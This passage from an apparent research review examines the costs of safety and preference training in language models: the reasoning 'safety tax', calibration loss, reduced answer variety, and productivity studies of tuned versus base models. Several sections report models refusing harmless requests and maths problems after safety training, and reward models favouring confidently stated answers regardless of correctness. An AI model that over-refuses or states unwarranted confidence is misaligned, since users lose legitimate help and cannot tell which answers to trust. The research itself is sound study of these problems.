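| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model ended up worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly a third of the time. Some of that seven-point drop may be noise, because the ten-point fall on AIME is only three of its 30 problems, and chance alone would typically move a GPQA score by three or four points. The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be noise.

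The measure of harm is also rough. As one example of a harmful request, Huang and colleagues print a question asking for a Spanish swear word, which a translator might reasonably want to know.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but their results for two other 32-billion-parameter models were more mixed. SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. For a model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The LIMO result suggests that the loss of reasoning ability is not simply a consequence of making a model safer.

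### Training on another model's writing

The DeepSeek model may have lost so little because SafeChain's chains of thought came from a larger model in the same family. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples resembling a model's own writing do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had the model rewrite its safety examples before training it on them.

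They asked the model to rewrite each chain of thought and each answer in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, on either the original or the rewritten examples. Before safety fine-tuning, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

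| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples removed about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Even with the rewritten examples, the model lost 9 to 16 points. The average for s1.1-32B on a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

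Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in style is a main cause of the tax. They show that the models whose answers to maths problems changed most also lost the most accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers anyway. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence, although rewriting may change more than style. DirectRefusal gives the model the same short piece of reasoning a thousand times, which may teach it to stop thinking early on every kind of question, and rewriting would break up that repetition.

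Some of the drop in accuracy may come from models refusing questions they could still answer. Xie and colleagues found that the safety-trained models relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they suggest that this helps explain why the answers to maths problems changed so much. A model that refuses an algebra problem scores zero on it, just like a model that has lost the ability to do algebra. This is the elicitation problem again, but here training has made the ability harder to draw out.

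A model also seems to need far fewer than a thousand examples to learn to refuse. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's rate of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600. Much of the damage may therefore come from training that adds little safety, although the model also refused many harmless requests after training on only ten examples.

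### Limiting how far the weights move

Changing the examples isn't the only way to reduce the loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept DirectRefusal as it was and restricted how training could change the network. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

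$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

α is a scaling constant. W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but with r at 1, training adjusts only 8,192.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected this to work because earlier research had linked refusal to one or a few directions inside a network. But fine-tuning all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model spread the change over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. They argued that most of that change was unnecessary for refusing and could disturb reasoning.

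The tests covered three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on maths, science and programming. With its rank (r) set to 1, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to the originals. A few scores fell slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's in programming, while the smallest model's rose. Changing only 16 layers in the middle of the network was often enough.

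This result suggests that the mismatch in style is not the whole explanation, since the same mismatched examples did little harm when training could change less of the network. The two explanations are compatible, because examples in an unfamiliar style may change the weights more when training is unrestricted. Xie and colleagues combined the two remedies and found no loss. The model s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% on reasoning and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time.

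The method has limits. Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simplified linear model in which the loss of the old skill grows with the amount of unneeded rank and shrinks with the number of directions the skill uses:

$$\text{loss of old skill} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{rank allowed} - \text{rank needed}}{\text{dimension of the old skill}}$$

Reasoning should be well protected because it uses many directions. Following simple instructions should use fewer and so be less protected, which fits the finding that LoRA stopped helping on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The safety tests covered only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

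In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) restrained the weights in another way. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. At every step it also pulls the weights partway back to their starting values. Training on 30 prompts reduced the unsafe answers of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Its accuracy on 200 maths problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting values, unsafe answers fell only to 13.8%, and accuracy dropped to 91.5%.

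Safety improved slightly with almost no loss of ability, but this result comes from a single training run on one model. The same AI judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, so the model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

### Training for safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training by running reinforcement learning on harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and problems in maths, programming and other subjects. A program or a grading model checked the answers to the problems. For harmful requests, another language model scored whether the chain of thought assessed the danger, whether the response avoided harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice.

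Each training step combines a change that improves safety, g_s, with a change that improves reasoning, g_r. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that the safety change would partly undo the reasoning change. In that case Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a network has only two weights, and reasoning improves along (1, 0) and safety along (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the correction removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning, leaving (0, 2), which doesn't affect reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for small steps, and it covers only the skills used in the reasoning problems.

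| DeepSeek model | Maths, programming and knowledge, before | After | Safe responses to jailbreaks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 47.4% | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 56.0% | 100.0% |

Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is roughly true of the averages, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop that a developer selling a programming assistant would notice.

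The special correction also explains only part of how the method preserves math ability. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, down from 92.8% before any safety training, which is a small loss compared with those from DirectRefusal. With the full method, the model scored 93.1%.

The size of the safety tax varies widely even when researchers use the same safety data, so no single figure for it would be reliable. When Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, its MATH-500 score fell from 81.4% to 54.3%. Sun and colleagues used the same data on a different starting model of the same size, and its score fell from 92.8% to 90.4%. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with nearly the same settings. Both groups found that its GPQA score fell to about 35%, but one reported a MATH-500 score of 48.8%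 and the other 74.4%.

### How far the results apply to large developers

Most of these experiments add a short round of safety training to a finished model. Huang and colleagues call theirs a simplified version of how companies produce reasoning models. DeepSeek's account of R1, which they cite, describes a late stage of reinforcement learning that trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. That stage is closer to Sun and colleagues' method than to training on a thousand refusals alone.

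Mixing reasoning problems into safety training should reduce the loss of ability, much as mixing in pre-training text did for InstructGPT. When Sun and colleagues left the reasoning problems out, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench, and was no safer.

They also applied their method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This is the best evidence here about a very large model, but one knowledge test can't rule out larger losses in mathematics or programming.

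Some models from larger organisations both reason well and reliably refuse harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models: two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from the Qwen family. Latif and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, the finished reasoning version to 7.6%, and the finished version without long reasoning to 3.9%. Neither study measured whether the reasoning models would have been more capable with less safety training.

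Testing whether harmlessness training makes a model less able requires comparing a helpful-only model with its safety-trained counterpart. Bai and colleagues came close in 2022. They trained one assistant only to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless, and found the second very helpful and much less harmful. But they compared the two assistants using people's ratings, and their accuracy tests compared only the second with the base model. Large models showed no average loss on those tests, so any damage from the harmlessness data was either small or offset by gains from the rest of the training.

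Companies that keep helpful-only versions of current models, as Anthropic does, are well placed to run the full comparison. They would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a safety-trained model might refuse to answer a benchmark question about viruses that it could answer correctly.

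## What do accuracy scores miss?

An accuracy score counts how many answers are right. It doesn't show whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, or how many other good answers it could have given. Preference training can therefore make a model worse without changing its accuracy. It can damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and it can reduce the variety of answers the model gives to the same request.

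### How training sharpens a model's probabilities

Both losses can occur because RLHF, in its ideal form, reweights answers by exp(reward/β). If two answers start at 50% each and have rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of the favoured answer rises to e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, when β is 0.5, and to about 98% when β is 0.25.

Suppose the two answers are different dates for a historical event, and on questions like this each is right half the time. The reward model scores one date higher for a reason unrelated to truth, such as a more assured tone. After training, the model gives that date 88% or 98% of the time. It is now far too confident, because its accuracy on such questions is still 50%.

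If the two answers are instead equally good names for a café, neither is wrong, and the loss appears only when several people ask:

| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured answer | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| How often it is right, if the reward has nothing to do with truth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that ten people who ask all get the same answer | 0.2% | 28% | 83% |

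The result depends only on the difference in reward divided by β. A difference of 0.1 with β at 0.05 also produces 88%, so even a slight preference can have this effect when β is small. If the rewards were equal, both answers would stay at 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one likely source of such slight preferences, typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer familiar text when they compare answers.

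### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, by asking it to state a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. These methods can give different results for the same model.

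The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into M groups by confidence, often ten, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in group m, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives 40 more with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

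A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A user couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), or test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

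### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2023 OpenAI published two calibration plots for GPT-4, based on part of the MMLU benchmark. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. After post-training, the match was much worse, even though RLHF had barely changed GPT-4's average exam score.

Developers have rarely published such plots since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results among dozens of benchmarks. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

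Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to each option:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
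| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy rose in every pair, but the average calibration error also rose, from about 6 points to 22. The larger tuned model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one but worse than its own base version. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training itself, with only 2.7 points due to putting the question in the chat format.

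Results for stated confidence are less consistent. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) asked three base models and their tuned versions how likely their answers were to be right. On a test of school science, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.2% both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The base model had been very underconfident, so the error in its stated confidence fell from 33.0 points to 8.5. Across three models and three tests, tuning made stated confidence more accurate in six of nine cases but increased the error in the models' underlying probabilities in all nine.

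Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that tuning made stated percentages worse in all six of their models. Their result may differ from that of Proskurina and colleagues because they asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options, including the wrong ones, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model preferred.

### Why preference training makes models overconfident

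Pre-training on next-token prediction penalises misplaced confidence. In the example of the two dates, a model that gives each date 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives one date 88% when that date is right half the time has an average loss of 1.13, because the heavy penalty for being wrong outweighs the small gain from being right. Pre-training would push this second model back towards 50%, but a reward for the preferred answer would not.

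In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop this argument into a theory and test it in more than 650 experiments. They asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Tuned models were often overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the version with only instruction tuning was better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

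The theory applies only when a model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. With a long chain of thought it can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration in a modern reasoning model, whatever preference training it has had.

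Instruction tuning isn't always harmless either. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration error of the open model Olmo2 7B on trivia questions after each stage of post-training. It was 16.3 points after instruction tuning, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used the average probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence. That probability also depends on how the answer is phrased, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

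Reward models can also directly reward a chatbot for claiming to be sure. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this cut an 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its scores:

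$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% stated confidence, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment also reduced the error without lowering accuracy much, so overconfidence results at least partly from how developers design the reward.

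### Recovering a model's confidence

Users can recover some of the lost calibration without retraining the model. Tan and colleagues had the tuned model write an answer, then gave the question and answer to its base model and averaged the probabilities that the base model assigned to each token. Across three models and five sets of questions, this cut calibration error by an average of 56% compared with using the tuned model's own probabilities.

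The remaining error varied widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 17.3 points to 3.1 on trivia questions, but only from 52.6 to 29.6 on SQuAD. To reduce computation, Tan and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't run the whole base model. It uses a single linear map, trained to convert the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, and it worked nearly as well. If such a simple map can recover the information, post-training can't have erased it completely.

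The method needs access to the base model, which customers of closed models don't have. They could try putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it. In open models the difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where moving the answer to the user's message lowered the calibration error by 8 to 11 points.

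Asking a chatbot the same question in several wordings is another way to estimate its uncertainty without access to the base model. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that one answer to each of six paraphrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than six answers to one wording. But their test measured only whether wrong answers came with more uncertainty, not whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

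### When confidence matters at work

Calibration matters most when a worker has to decide whether to check an answer. Suppose a paralegal can verify a citation for $5 of her time, and a wrong citation costs the firm $100. She should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. If the chatbot reports 97% confidence, she skips the check, which is sensible if it is right 97% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time, skipping the check saves $5 but costs the firm $20 on average. She would have checked if an equally accurate chatbot had reported 80% confidence.

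Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give similar cases from law and medicine, where models have confidently invented court decisions and drug doses. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions, faces the same decision when it must choose whether to act, ask a person or stop. A firm that lets an agent act alone above a set confidence level needs the agent's confidence scores to be meaningful.

Calibration matters less when another check will catch the model's mistakes. A programmer can run tests regardless of the model's stated confidence, and a manager who reads every email before sending it doesn't need a confidence estimate.

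### An experiment with essay writers

Calibration applies to questions with a right answer, but much office work has many acceptable answers. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether a tuned model makes different people's writing more alike. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school.

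In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, each on a different topic and in random order. Pressing the tab key brought up five suggested continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per assisted essay. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition.

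Padmakumar and He used another language model to reduce each essay to its key points. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of those points overlapped with the points from the other essays on the same topic.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points that were distinct (one of four settings) | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
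| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Requests for suggestions per essay | – | 9.62 | 9.15 |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Share of text from the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |

The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups, while the GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from essays people wrote alone. Writers did not use one model significantly more than the other, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the result. The loss of variety came from InstructGPT's suggestions, while the text that writers typed themselves remained as varied as before.

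The effect was small. Similarity was 8% higher with InstructGPT than without help, and 5% higher than with GPT-3. But the writers wrote about two-thirds of each essay themselves, and the effect might be larger for someone who lets a chatbot write the whole text. The experiment used only one pair of models, both now old, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is with current chatbots.

### Sameness across current chatbots

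Newer studies still find repetition, both within one model and between models from different developers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports both kinds in a large collection of open-ended requests from real users. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a creativity task that involves producing unrelated words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families.

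Switching between different companies' chatbots may not help much if they give similar answers. Preference training may not be the only cause of this similarity. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) investigates base models as a possible source, and cites evidence that models trained on another model's writing inherit its lack of variety.

Comparisons between stages of training give better evidence that post-training contributes to the lack of variety in models' output. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which tuned models repeatedly gave the same answer when asked to draw at random from a range of possibilities. The repetition increased at every stage of post-training, even though the models could describe the correct range when asked. Proskurina and colleagues had each model write five explanations for the same answer and found that the explanations were more alike after tuning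 in all nine comparisons. On one test, this remained true when they compared only explanations of equal length for the same answer.

The same tuning that made Llama's explanations more alike also made its stated confidence more accurate on two of the three tests, so a developer who fixes either variety or calibration can't assume the other is fixed too.

### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to ask for more than one answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that one answer from GPT-4o covered about 6% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions. Asking for up to 10 answers raised this to 48%, and up to 100 raised it to 93%. The model could produce the other answers but would rarely have given them first.

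In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that this did no better overall than simply asking for many answers. With GPT-4o and up to 50 answers, coverage was 84% with one version of verbalized sampling and 90% with the plain request.

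The random choice can still matter when many people use the same prompt. If a hundred people each ask for five names and choose the first, the longer list doesn't make their choices more varied. The answers may also be worse, since *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that prompts for more variety often lower quality.

Developers can also change the model by putting some of the base model's original layers back into the tuned model, as *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes. In three model families, this gave more varied answers to open-ended questions while keeping a high share of them correct, and it worked alongside verbalized sampling. The result resembles the gains from averaging a model's weights from before and after preference training, and suggests that tuned models keep much of the variety that their usual answers don't show.

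### When sameness is costly

Sameness does little harm in a routine email. A customer who asks when a parcel will arrive doesn't mind if thousands of others got the same wording, and a company may want its staff to give consistent answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in language models, places creative writing and brainstorming among the tasks where users want different answers. It also cites research finding that people who used a language model for creative work came up with more similar ideas.

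The harm is greatest when a group needs different ideas from its members. Suppose there are ten equally good ideas for a product, and ten employees each ask a chatbot for one. If the chatbot is equally likely to give each idea, the group can expect about 6.5 different ones. If training has raised the probability of one idea to 80% and the other nine share the remaining 20%, the group can expect fewer than three. Each employee still gets a good idea just as quickly, so a measure of individual productivity would show no loss.

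This example assumes far more sharpening than the small effect Padmakumar and He found would justify, and their experiment didn't measure the value of the lost variety. A manager can also easily avoid some of the loss by asking one person for a long list or having people write down their own ideas before they open the chatbot. These fixes are harder to arrange when the people work for competing firms or don't know one another, as with job applicants whose cover letters all make the same points.

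## Are people more productive with a tuned model than with a base model?

People do better with a tuned model when they have to ask for what they need in words. In one experiment, users of a tuned version of GPT-3 answered 69% of quiz questions correctly, compared with 48% for users of the base model. When the model continues text a person has started, the advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears. Experiments in which people use models to do tasks are more direct evidence about productivity than test scores or ratings. But few of them compare models that were trained differently, and the main ones used models now several years old.

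### Five tasks with four models

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had crowdworkers do five kinds of task with one of four models. Two of the models, text-davinci-001 and the much smaller text-babbage-001, were tuned versions of GPT-3. The other two, davinci (the large base version of GPT-3) and AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo, had no instruction tuning. Each task used the same interface for every model, so comparing text-davinci-001 with davinci comes close to isolating the effect of tuning.

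That tuning did not include RLHF. According to OpenAI's index of its models, the company trained text-davinci-001 and text-babbage-001 on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives a similar account of the next model in the series, davinci-002, and contrasts it with davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The experiment therefore measures the effect of instruction tuning on examples chosen partly by human ratings, and can't show what RLHF would have added.

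### Answering quiz questions

In the question-answering task, 342 people took a multiple-choice quiz on subjects such as nutrition and US foreign policy. Each person could consult one model on half the questions and worked alone on the rest. The model received only what the user typed, which might not include the question or the answer options.

| | text-davinci-001 (tuned, large) | text-babbage-001 (tuned, small) | davinci (base, large) | J1-Jumbo (base, large) |
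|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Requests to the model per question | 1.78 | 2.57 | 2.66 | 2.32 |
| Minutes per question | 1.36 | 1.77 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | 3.26 |

The 21-point gap between text-davinci-001 and davinci is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Based on these figures, users of text-davinci-001 produced roughly 30 correct answers an hour, and users of davinci roughly 14. The difference in speed is less certain than the difference in accuracy, and Lee and colleagues don't mark it as statistically significant. But even at equal speed, the tuned model's users would have produced 44% more correct answers.

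The small tuned model did about as well as the two large base models. Tuning seems to have made up for a big difference in size, as it did when OpenAI's labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to GPT-3.

Some of the base models' disadvantage came from how people prompted them. One davinci user reported getting better responses by typing "cancer is caused by..." than by asking what causes cancer. As the quiz went on, people phrased fewer of their requests as questions, whichever model they had. Questions worked mainly with the tuned models, so users of davinci and J1-Jumbo were more likely to switch to unfinished sentences.

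Each person used a model for only about five questions, so the experiment mostly measured beginners. Someone who used davinci every day might learn to phrase requests well, which would narrow the gap. An employer would still have to pay for the time staff spent learning this, and pay again for each new hire.

The quiz also showed that a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well people do with its help. On nutrition questions, text-babbage-001 was the least accurate of the four models by itself, yet its users tied for the best score. On foreign policy questions, text-davinci-001 and davinci each scored higher alone than people did using them.

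### Tasks where the advantage shrank

For the crossword task, 350 people spent half an hour on one of five puzzles with a model in a chat window. Users of text-davinci-001 filled in 63% of the letters correctly and users of davinci 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. Users of text-babbage-001 filled in 47% correctly.

People rated text-davinci-001 as the most helpful model on every puzzle, but its users were significantly more accurate on only one of the five. On another, people with either tuned model did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the tuned models' fluent, confident mistakes misled people. When asked who won the 2018 World Cup, for example, text-babbage-001 gave the United States as the answer. The gap between text-davinci-001's users and davinci's users was larger on clues about facts (78% and 59% correct) than on wordplay (42% and 37%).

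In the dialogue task, 189 people chatted with a model about everyday social situations. They found 94% of text-davinci-001's replies sensible, compared with 89% of davinci's, and more often felt that the tuned model understood them or connected with them emotionally. But they judged only 83% of its replies specific to what they had said, compared with 92% of davinci's. When the researchers sampled five of text-davinci-001's replies to a user who had a cat, all five included a question about the cat's name. This resembles the loss of variety in other tuned models. People were equally inclined to keep talking to either model.

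The last two tasks involved writing. In one, people corrected the model's summaries of news articles. In the other, they had ten minutes to write as many sentences expressing a given metaphor as they could, and could request five suggestions at a time.

| Task | Measure | text-davinci-001 | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Words changed per summary | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Summaries | Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
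| Metaphors | Minutes per sentence | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Metaphors | Suggestions accepted | 51% | 71% |
| Metaphors | Overall quality, judged by other people | 78% | 88% |

The base model did at least as well on metaphors. Its users worked faster, and other people rated their sentences higher, but only the difference in accepted suggestions was statistically significant. Just 32 people took part, so this is much weaker evidence than the quiz result.

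Differences in the prompts between tasks help explain the results. In the quiz and the crosswords, the prompt contained only the user's own words. In the other three tasks, the system put worked examples before the user's words, including sample conversations, a news story with its summary, and three metaphors each paired with a suitable sentence. These showed davinci what kind of text to produce, much as examples helped GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparison with InstructGPT.

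This can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways. Writing a metaphor has no single right answer, and a writer looking for ideas may benefit from the base model's greater variety. A better test would be to run the quiz twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

### Programming by chat and by autocomplete

Programmers can ask a model for code in a chat window or accept its suggestions as they type. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of help with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as possible. One group had no model. The others had either a chat window beside the editor or an autocomplete tool that offered code whenever they stopped typing for two seconds. The models didn't have access to the task description, so programmers had to convey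 what they wanted through their code, comments or messages.

The experiment covered seven models in four families. Code Llama is Meta's family of open models for programming. Its base versions supplied the autocomplete suggestions, while its tuned versions answered in chat.

| Family | Autocomplete | Chat | Change from 400 seconds per task without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | Base | Tuned | +10 seconds |
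| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | Base | Tuned | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | GPT-3.5-turbo | −78 seconds |
| GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o | −60 seconds |

Only the GPT-3.5 group saved a statistically significant amount of time, about a fifth. The GPT-4o result is also less reliable because the researchers added that group later and did not assign people to it at random.

No group completed significantly more tasks than the programmers without a model. People completed 3.6 tasks on average, so saving 78 seconds on each would free less than five minutes, which is too short for another task, since a typical one took six minutes.

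Within each model family, programmers performed about equally well with autocomplete and chat, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. GPT-3.5 scored 6.3 out of 10 in chat, compared with 5.1 for chat and autocomplete together. Programmers' preferences also predicted their speed poorly. They accepted 9% of suggestions from the smaller Code Llama and 5% from the larger one, but finished tasks faster with the larger one.

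The experiment can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the interface, because in the Code Llama groups everyone with chat had a tuned model and everyone with autocomplete had a base model. Typing out a request and copying the answer takes time, so chat could have slowed people down by about as much as tuning helped them. The similar performance with chat and autocomplete therefore doesn't show that tuning made no difference to speed.

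The GPT-3.5 groups can't be used to compare a tuned model with a base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode as "not a true base model", because it too had RLHF. That leaves the Code Llama groups, which had roughly 25 to 35 people each. With groups this small, Mozannar and colleagues estimated that programmers who chatted with the larger Code Llama were 22.8% faster than those who chatted with the smaller one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. An experiment with that much uncertainty could easily miss a difference of 10% or 15% between a base model and a tuned one.

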